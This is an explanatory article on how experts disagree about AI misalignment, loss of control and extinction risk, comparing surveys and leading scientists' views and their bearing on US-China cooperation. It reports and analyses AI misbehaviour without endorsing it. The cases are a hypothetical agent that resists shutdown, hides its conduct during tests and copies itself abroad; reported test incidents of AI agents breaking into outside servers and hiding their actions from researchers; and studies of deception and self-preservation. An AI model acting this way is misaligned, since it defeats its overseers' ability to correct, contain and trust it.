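# Expert disagreement over AI misalignment and its effect on international cooperation

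## What is disputed, and why it matters between states

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Scientists disagree about how dangerous misalignment could become. Some expect that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction, while equally qualified scientists find such outcomes implausible. The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and that Norbert Wiener warned less than a decade later that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced that leading AI scientists and the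 heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). An agreement to restrain the technology would therefore have to bind two governments that compete for it. A danger that threatens both could give them a reason to hold back, so the dispute among computer scientists over whether misalignment is such a danger matters for diplomacy.

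### Misalignment, loss of control and extinction

Developers train modern AI models on data and feedback rather than programming their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a model will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes two ways in which an unintended goal can arise. First, the goal that developers set may be a poor stand-in for the one they intended. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. Second, the model may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

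Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, but official definitions differ on how severe the failure must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring that the system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Engineers who cannot stop an agent for one afternoon have arguably lost control in the European sense but not in the stricter one. Two experts can therefore give very different probabilities for "loss of control" while expecting the same events.

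Extinction risk here means the probability that humanity dies out because of AI. Some estimates also count outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their influence over the future.

An example shows how misalignment, loss of control and extinction are connected. Suppose a company trains an AI agent, a system that plans and acts by itself, to run its data centres, and rewards it for every hour without an interruption. The company wants a reliable service, but the highest-scoring behaviour includes preventing engineers from switching the agent off, since the hours stop counting when it is off. This misalignment is a nuisance in a weak agent, because the engineers notice and retrain it. A far more capable agent might conceal the behaviour during tests, copy itself to servers abroad and keep running after the engineers cut the power, at which point they have lost control. Extinction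 would require much more, because the agent, or a great many copies of it, would need enough power over electricity, food, weapons or laboratories that its resistance to interference could kill people everywhere.

According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Sceptics can dispute any of these conditions. There is some evidence so far, but not much. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study gave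 strong grounds for expecting its laboratory results to hold in ordinary use. Sceptics will stress the artificial settings, while worried scientists will answer that the studies covered systems only up to mid-2025, and that nobody can responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities.

Misalignment and loss of control can also occur without each other. Uuk and colleagues point out that developers might keep a misaligned system under control with enough safety measures. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would cause humans to lose control even if no AI gained it. People might also hand over one decision after another until nobody can follow what the AI systems are doing, or someone might deliberately build a system to escape oversight. Most of the expert disagreement, however, concerns misaligned systems that actively resist correction, which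 are harder to recover from than systems that merely behave unpredictably.

### Who counts as an expert

Journalists and governments apply the word "expert" to at least four kinds of people, who know different things.

Large surveys usually sample researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS. These researchers understand how present systems work, but many have never studied the arguments about future ones. Alignment researchers have studied those arguments closely, but people who already believe in the danger are more likely to enter the field. Staff at the leading laboratories see models before the public does, but they work for firms with money at stake. Forecasters, including superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting contests), are skilled at judging probabilities, but no contest can have tested that skill on human extinction.

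Estimates of how seriously experts take AI risk depend on which group is surveyed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with machine-learning experience whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The size of the gap is unreliable because safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. Its direction is what one would expect, since people who worry about these risks are more likely to choose careers in safety research.

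Even these labels are broad. An engineer who builds ordinary machine-learning products and a scientist who tests an unreleased frontier model both count as "industry". Field's industry respondents were the least worried of the three groups, yet the warnings of September 2026 came from inside the industry. Veiga reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%. Zheng (郑, 2026) questions the motives behind such warnings in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai on how China and the United States could cooperate against loss of control. Zheng finds it odd that the American firms that issue the warnings have carried on racing. Zheng does not think this proves that they are spreading panic on purpose, but does not rule out that talk of safety also serves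 their competitive position.

Some panels try to avoid this problem by mixing the groups. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as bringing together AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters. Mixing prevents any one profession from supplying the whole answer, but someone must still decide how many people to invite from each group.

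### The argument for cooperation

The case for agreement between rival states has three steps:

1. An AI system beyond human control would harm every state, including the one that built it.
2. Rival states therefore have a common interest in preventing such a system, whatever else divides them.
3. That interest can support commitments between them, meaning promises that limit what they may do or oblige them to act, at some cost to themselves.

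The opening claim distinguishes this danger from an ordinary arms race, where the winning state gains a weapon it controls. A state that wins a race to build an AI it cannot control gains no such advantage, and the software can cross its borders as easily as any other state's.

There is some precedent for rivals cooperating to reduce AI risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists the need for collective action against a risk as one reason for rivals to cooperate. It gives the example of the November 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Zheng makes a similar case from the Chinese side, arguing that the two countries can compare tests and warn each other of serious incidents without sharing model weights or trade secrets. The political threshold for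 cooperation may be fairly low. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Presidents Trump and Xi need only acknowledge that "AI poses risks to both countries" (*A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, ABC News, 2026).

Expert disagreement undermines the claim that an uncontrolled AI would harm everyone. Governments cannot check this claim directly because it concerns systems that do not yet exist, so they depend on scientists to tell them whether such systems are possible and how they would behave. When scientists contradict one another, a government has grounds to doubt that it faces the danger at all. It then has no reason to see a common interest with its rival, and promising to slow down looks like a sacrifice that benefits only the other side. Convincing one government is not enough,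 because a risk is shared in the sense that matters here only when it threatens several states, each state believes in it, and each believes that the others do too.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and cooperation with China. Trump warned that regulation would help China overtake the United States, while China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", ABC News reports. Each government saw the proposal as an advantage for the other. Doubt about the danger was only one cause of these reactions. Amodei also wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales to China, which Beijing could oppose whatever it thought about loss of control.

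The case for restraint can survive expert disagreement, since states often protect themselves against events that will probably never happen. If restraint requires a sacrifice of *C*, and lowers the probability of a catastrophe with harm *H* by an amount *p*, then restraint is worthwhile whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Where *H* is the loss of everything, even a very small *p* seems sufficient. Sceptics reply that the two should not be multiplied when nobody can estimate *p* or put a bound on *H*, and that the same reasoning would justify sacrifices to avert any disaster a person can imagine. A further difficulty is unrelated to the science, because a state may fully believe in the danger and still prefer that its rival be the one to hold back.

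Washington and Beijing have agreed on a few things. At their September summit they decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The channel and the dialogue require little of either government, so they are equally compatible with the view that doubt about the danger blocks more demanding agreements and the view that ordinary rivalry does.

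### Four things to disagree about

People who disagree about AI risk may be disagreeing about different things. Zheng separates past incidents, judgements about what might follow from them, and policy choices, and insists that none can substitute for another. For relations between states, it helps to divide the judgements further into whether the danger is real, how likely it is and how soon it could come. What to do about it is a fourth question.

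Experts disagree about whether the danger is real. Field found that their beliefs cluster around two views. In the first, AI is a controllable tool with no goals of its own, which people can switch off if it goes wrong. In the second, sufficiently advanced AI is an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Someone who firmly holds the first view sees no risk of losing control, and so no probability to debate. A government that adopts this view will see no reason to cooperate on preventing loss of control, though it may still worry about criminals or enemies misusing AI.

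**How likely it is.** A risk estimate (informally, "p(doom)") is the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe by a given date. The catastrophe, the date and any assumptions need to be stated. In mid-2026 the LEAP organisers asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Neither figure is an estimate of extinction, which is a much more extreme outcome. Part of the apparent dispute about danger may be a dispute about the speed of progress.

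Experts disagree about how soon AI could become dangerous, which matters to governments because treaties take a long time. According to Veiga, Amodei warned in September 2026 that, without more work on safeguards, swarming AI agents could be capable of seizing the internet within a year, perhaps within six months. In Field's earlier survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AI able to outperform the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. A government that thinks the danger is real but fifty years away can accept the case for cooperation and still postpone the work. The United Nations panel describes the opposite risk, that evidence will arrive too late to act on.

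People who agree on everything else can still disagree about what to do. One may want a slowdown, another more research, and a third a faster programme at home so that a less careful country does not build advanced AI first. Opponents of a slowdown also point to its downsides. Zheng cites Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, who argues that policy debate neglects what is lost by failing to develop and use AI. These disagreements do not remove the common interest, and they cause problems only when governments try to turn that interest into commitments.

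The four questions are easy to confuse. In Field's sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the respondents held both opinions. The two are consistent, because a person can think the usual estimates are too high and still think the danger deserves scientists' attention. A politician who quotes only the first figure will give the impression that the profession sees little to worry about.

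### What AI systems can do in December 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but could not yet work autonomously for long periods. In July the United Nations panel cited a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. As of December, the February description is out of date, because the strongest agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

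AI models have also broken into computer systems that their developers did not mean them to enter. During tests, three Anthropic models hacked into three other organisations, and OpenAI models broke into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. Veiga notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases. The intrusions were not loss of control in the strict sense, because the companies discovered and disclosed them. The United Nations panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems do not yet exist.

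## How far apart researchers are in surveys

Surveys of experts' views on extinction from AI have produced very different headline results. Much of the difference comes from the questions asked and the people who answered them, but experts within each group also disagree widely. The largest surveys of AI researchers predate today's strongest agents. In 2023, half of the researchers who answered one survey put the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or more. In 2024, only 3% of respondents to another survey named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, as their greatest worry about AI. In February 2026, a group of safety leaders gave a median probability of 25%.

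### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but the 2023 survey still appears to be the latest with published results.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports both the 2022 and 2023 waves. In the summer of 2022 the team surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 took part. In October 2023 they added three conferences and a journal, wrote to around 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

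Almost every respondent faced two questions about extinction. One concerned the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a probability that these effects would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The other question, near the end, concerned AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of it and assigned them at random:

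- a general version, with no stated cause or deadline;
- a version in which the catastrophe happens because humans cannot control advanced AI systems;
- a version limited to the next 100 years.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer was 10% for the question about control and 5% for the others. The questions that were already in use in 2022 had the same medians that year, and the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016.

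Researchers' expectations about timing changed much more. In 2022, their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060. A year later, after the launch of ChatGPT, that date was 2047, but the median risk estimate was still 5%. Perhaps most researchers think the danger depends little on when such machines arrive. Or they may write 5% when they consider something unlikely but do not want to rule it out.

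In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many respondents were unsure, so news coverage that divides researchers into believers and deniers will misrepresent them.

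### Median, mean and spread

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers to the general version of the extinction question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A worried minority can pull the mean well above the median, because the median is the middle answer and doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are.

It is possible to work out roughly how worried the upper half must have been. Let *L* be the average answer in the lower half of the respondents and *U* the average in the upper half. Then

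(*L* + *U*) / 2 = 16.2%.

Nobody in the less worried half of respondents gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a probability above 5%, so that half's average is at most 5%. Given the average across all respondents, the more worried half's average is at least 27.4%.

Suppose ten researchers estimate a risk at 0%, 0%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 78%. Their median estimate is 5% and their mean is 16.2%. One official could correctly report that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk, another that researchers on average see a 16% risk, and a third that estimates range from 0% to 78%. If the most worried researcher changed 78% to 8%, the mean would fall to 9.2% but the median would stay at 5%. The median would also be 5% if all ten researchers agreed on 5%.

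Respondents' answers varied widely. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. On the general version, the median was 5%, but roughly four in ten researchers gave a figure at least twice as high. No more than 12% gave a figure between 5% and 10%, probably in large part because people favor round numbers.

For a government deciding whether it shares a danger with its rival, the spread of estimates may matter more than either average. Officials can accurately cite plenty of qualified researchers with estimates near zero or plenty with estimates above 10%, depending on whether they want reassurance or want to sound the alarm.

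A survey can estimate researchers' average forecast precisely even when they disagree. The confidence interval around the 2023 forecast of high-level machine intelligence is narrower than the one for 2022. Grace and colleagues explain that the larger sample let them estimate the average more precisely, and that the narrower interval does not mean individual forecasts had moved closer together.

### How the wording changes the answer

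The 10% median for the version about control is hard to reconcile with the 5% median for the general version, which a separate group answered. The general version covers any catastrophe in which advances in AI destroy or disempower humanity, including those that happen because people cannot control AI, so the narrower event cannot be more probable. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. More than half of respondents gave at least 10% only on the control version, so a journalist could truthfully write that most AI researchers see a risk of 10% or more, or that most do not, depending on which question the journalist cites.

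A deadline made no difference to the median estimate, which was 5% both for the next 100 years and with no time limit. Someone who thinks almost all the danger falls within those 100 years could consistently give both answers, but the match also suggests that many respondents were giving a general impression of the risk and paying little attention to the date.

Grace and colleagues found larger framing effects in the questions about timing. They asked some people for the probability that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by a given year, and asked others for the year by which that probability would reach a given level. The 50% point was 34 years away for people given fixed years and 17 years away for people given fixed probabilities. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans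 at every task by 2047, but the date for a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable was 2116. Since an occupation consists largely of tasks, the two dates ought to be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are so far apart, and note that the questions also differed in their instructions and in what came before them.

Grace discusses an even more extreme case on the AI Impacts blog. Karger and colleagues, who ran a forecasting contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had one group of people write the probability of extinction as "1 in X". Beforehand they showed this group the odds of some rare events, such as death from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000). The answers were almost a million times lower than answers to a different prompt. If researchers reacted the same way, they might believe the danger is negligible despite their 5% estimate.

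Grace doubts that people who answered 5% really had a tiny probability in mind. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million, and who felt they had to enter a whole percentage, would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant a tiny number. Grace adds that people who say they have thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who have not. One would expect their estimates to be lower if people came to see the numbers as absurd after thinking about them.

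These replies make a simple error of scale unlikely. They do less to rule out the possibility that many respondents had no estimate until they were asked for one. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to the questions themselves. He was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023, but he declined to take part after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He said many of them were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, and argued that framing a survey this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

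The way survey questions were posed may have raised some answers. One question presented an argument that AI could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, then asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, without offering a counterargument. A researcher who has never considered human extinction from AI learns from a question about it that other people do, and may regard zero as an overconfident answer.

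Grace replies that the survey is less one-sided than its reputation suggests. Half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality, authoritarian rulers and dangerous groups before they saw any mention of extinction. The team also tested how people understood the questions by having them think aloud as they answered. Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent across wordings and that nobody should treat them as reliable forecasts, but thinks they are valuable because they disprove a common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. The surveys support that modest conclusion, but they give much less support for using exactly 5% in a calculation.

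AI Impacts added the phrase about disempowerment to capture futures in which people survive but are permanently powerless, and Grace concedes that respondents may have had these in mind more often than extinction. A headline that shortens the result to "5% risk of extinction" therefore overstates what the researchers said.

### Who chooses to answer

Dietterich's refusal also illustrates a selection effect. If sceptics decline to respond because they dislike the questions, the results will overstate how worried the profession is. 15% of the invited researchers responded, so the views of the rest are unknown.

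Grace offers several reasons to think that the bias is small. The team wrote individually to every author they could contact, offered payment and sent reminders, so the survey did not circulate mainly among people interested in safety. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, so few of them quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers probably made up no more than about a tenth of the sample. Most importantly, respondents who had thought little or very little about the matter also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to campaign about it.

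Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone invited, might have refused because of their opinions, though Grace thinks the true figure is lower. Suppose the 10% figure is correct, all of these people were sceptics who would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who did answer. The true median would then lie at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5% on the questions about extinction or disempowerment. If half of the non-respondents were such sceptics, the median would be lower, and no survey can rule that out from its own answers.

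Uneven participation can also push estimates down. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia participated at 84% of the overall rate and had higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation made the sample slightly less worried than the population it was drawn from. Women participated at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of that population.

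Self-selection has a much stronger effect when respondents have chosen to attend an event on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at a discussion of AI existential risk at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, and their median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The question was slightly modified from the AI Impacts survey. The paper attributes the difference from that survey's results partly to self-selection, but also to the changed wording, a different population and more than two years of progress in AI. The audience's answers are very little evidence of what AI researchers believe, though a careless report could easily present them as the opinion of "people who study the issue at Harvard".

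### What worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers (Tech Brew, 2025). The team thought that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the team, explains that they instead asked people in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" They classified the replies by hand after finding that automated methods captured less of what people had written. Only 3% of the researchers gave an existential risk as their main worry.

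This result is compatible with the AI Impacts median. A researcher could give human extinction a 10% chance and think it almost certain that AI will flood politics with false information. Asked for one worry, that researcher may well choose the false information, because it is already happening and seems possible to address. If every researcher ranked extinction second, an open question that allowed one answer would record no concern about it. The 3% is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how likely any of them think extinction is.

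The AI Impacts respondents expressed similar priorities when given the chance. More than half said that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, among other things, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace has also noticed that AI researchers often express more concern about other problems than about extinction. Critics of the extinction debate can fairly cite the UCL result as evidence that extinction does not dominate most researchers' concerns, but not that most researchers think it has no realistic chance of happening.

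Most of the people contacted for each survey did not respond, and the UCL survey had the lower response rate, at 4%. Grace also objects that the UCL team did not explain clearly how it chose whom to invite, reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but the difference in response rates is large. The 3% figure also depends on how the team categorised replies. A reply such as "that we lose control of it" might refer to the end of humanity or to a badly run power station.

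The UCL team defended the survey as a guide to how people who are close to the technology and influence its direction see its risks, rather than as a set of predictions. The team also found that researchers and the public agreed surprisingly well about which risks matter most, although they differed about the benefits.

A third kind of survey question is about what should be done. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This does not show that they consider catastrophe likely. A researcher could put the risk of extinction at 5%, worry most about misinformation and still want a slowdown, because they think 5% is far too high or that society needs time to adapt to the less dramatic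 harms.

### Comparing probabilities across groups

Other surveys did ask for probabilities, and their results are easier to compare with those of AI Impacts. In February 2026, the people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, answered a questionnaire before the summit began, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. By the middle of that year, LEAP, the panel of experts and forecasters, was asking about mass deaths.

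| Group and date | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100, if AI progresses slowly to 2030 | 2% |
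| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100, if AI progresses rapidly to 2030 | 10% |

The safety leaders and the AI researchers considered nearly the same outcome over a fairly similar period, so the wording can explain little of the fivefold gap between their estimates. The surveys were more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time, so some of the researchers surveyed in 2023 would probably give higher estimates today. But worried people going into safety work, a pattern already visible in Field's survey, must account for a good part of the gap. Familiarity with the arguments may also raise estimates, though in the AI Impacts sample, respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave only somewhat higher estimates than the rest, still well below 25%.

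Safety leaders also disagree among themselves. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%, so some must have given very high estimates. A government that consulted only this community would hear that the danger is serious, but it would still not get an agreed figure.

LEAP's two medians also differ by a factor of five, depending only on how fast AI progresses. Expectations about speed may explain part of the gap between the safety leaders and the AI researchers, because the safety leaders expect advanced AI soon. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was 2033. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at everything, a higher bar.

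LEAP's 10% and the safety leaders' 25% still refer to different outcomes, so they don't show that the panel is less than half as worried. A pandemic made with the help of AI that killed a billion people, but from which humanity recovered, would count only in LEAP's survey, while a bloodless and permanent takeover by AI would count only in the safety leaders' survey.

### Researchers in rival countries

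There is little evidence on how American and Chinese researchers differ, though that comparison would be the most useful one for relations between Washington and Beijing. The AI Impacts surveys group respondents by where they took their first degree. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. Together with their higher estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment, this is evidence against the idea that fear of AI is peculiarly Western. But the result does not show what the scientists who advise the Chinese government think, because "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea as well as China, and many people who studied there now work in American laboratories.

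*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey to fill this gap. It would ask experts in both countries what they think the risks are and how best to address each one. The paper predicts that a survey held now would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but might also reveal unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries. It also predicts that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent. The AI Impacts surveys show no sign of this up to 2023, since the median risk estimate stayed the same through seven years of rapid progress. However, that period ended before AI agents had broken into any outside company's servers.

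Officials can form their own views before computer scientists agree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of people much closer to government. Most of them expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence within a few years, and they were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten. Operating outside human control could mean either a catastrophe or a drone that armed forces have deliberately allowed to choose its own route.

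## The public split among leading scientists

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. Forlini reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that LeCun is not worried "at all" about extinction. Journalists call all three men "godfathers" of AI, and their dispute has become the best-known example of expert disagreement about the danger.

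A dispute between famous people shows that each position has an able defender, but not how many other researchers hold it. If 95 of 100 researchers accept a claim and five reject it, a broadcaster who invites one guest from each side will stage the same debate as if the field were evenly split. The guests are also likely to hold firm views, because a researcher who says "perhaps 5%, I'm not sure" makes a less interesting guest. The median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was usually 5%, which matches neither LeCun's view nor Hinton's, but the answers varied so widely that neither man is on the fringe.

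Reporters can interview a named scientist, ask a rival to respond and follow the argument for weeks, whereas a survey usually provides one story on the day it comes out. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), for example, presents nine experts who warn that AI could kill everyone. Zeteo could have found nine such experts whether or not most of their profession agreed with them. Governments also tend to meet scientists as individuals. Hinton was among the experts who briefed US lawmakers behind closed doors in September 2026, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). Such meetings are useful because a scientist can explain how a disaster might happen and answer questions about it. But officials who hear only from the most prominent scientists can easily misjudge how widely the field shares those scientists' views.

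### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton's main argument concerns subgoals, the intermediate aims an AI system adopts to achieve the goal people gave it. In an interview that Ma summarises, Hinton imagined asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide for their own benefit.

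Greater intelligence might therefore prevent that misunderstanding, but Hinton thinks a harder problem would remain. An agent with almost any task will do better if it keeps running and has more control over its surroundings, so it may pursue both without being asked. On this view, even a benevolent system much smarter than people would often "just take control away from us", because that is an efficient way to get things done.

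Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article on his dispute with Nvidia's chief executive, he first estimated the chance of catastrophic consequences in 2023, at about 10%, and raised the figure a year later. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his usual estimate is now a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, but *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) instead presents the same range as the chance of "societal collapse", which many people could survive.

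Scribner notes that in August 2026 Hinton called such estimates a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to be precise. He uses the figure to convey that the risk is serious, and says that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is imperfect, because a passenger can wait for the next bus and lose little, while a country that gave up advanced AI might forgo new medicines and economic growth. But Hinton isn't asking countries to give it up. He told the interviewer that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and he wants independent evaluators to test models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration checks that medicines are safe.

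Bengio reaches a similar conclusion but puts more emphasis on agency, a system's capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. If the danger comes from combining great ability with independent goals, developers could keep much of the ability and leave out the goals. The leading companies are instead building agents, because customers will pay for systems that work unsupervised.

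In October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed a letter calling for an international body on containment. Constantin reports that the body would set standards for confining AI models that can hack and keep a record of containment failures. A scientist could support both measures without accepting any particular probability of extinction.

### LeCun and Ng

LeCun's scepticism rests partly on his long-held view that large language models, which learn mainly from text, understand the physical world too poorly to reach human-level intelligence. He argues that more capable systems will need a different design, and that engineers can build objectives and safeguards into it. He also thinks people wrongly project human ambition onto machines, because evolution gave humans their desire to dominate one another and intelligence can exist without it.

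Hinton argues that an AI agent could seek control merely to finish a task, even if it did not want control for its own sake. LeCun's better reply is that designers choose the agent's task and limits, and can correct both as they learn more. Hinton doubts that they could still do so once a system is much smarter than they are.

Hinton and LeCun draw opposite lessons from the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hinton notes that people had recently dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue agents that learn to talk to one another. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had put them in "leaky" sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test software. He considers such incidents "totally preventable".

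Later events make prevention look harder than LeCun suggests. Ma reports that in September OpenAI disclosed further intrusions, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. Hinton also points out that the agents conspired to hide their actions from the researchers, which is hard to describe as following instructions. Still, ordinary weak security can explain repeated failures, and breaking into a server is very far from killing everyone. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's containment was poor, but much weaker evidence that containment would fail against a superhuman system.

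Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team and the online education company Coursera, is harsher about motives. In September 2026 he called the extinction warnings science fiction and a public-relations wave meant to shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He said the same at a US Senate forum in 2023. Ng has long objected that nobody can describe a convincing route from present systems to extinction, and that heavy rules would protect large companies from smaller and open-source competitors. If he is right about the rules, governments have a reason to write them carefully, but the danger could still be real. A corporate publicity campaign could also hardly explain the views of Hinton or of academics who work for no AI company.

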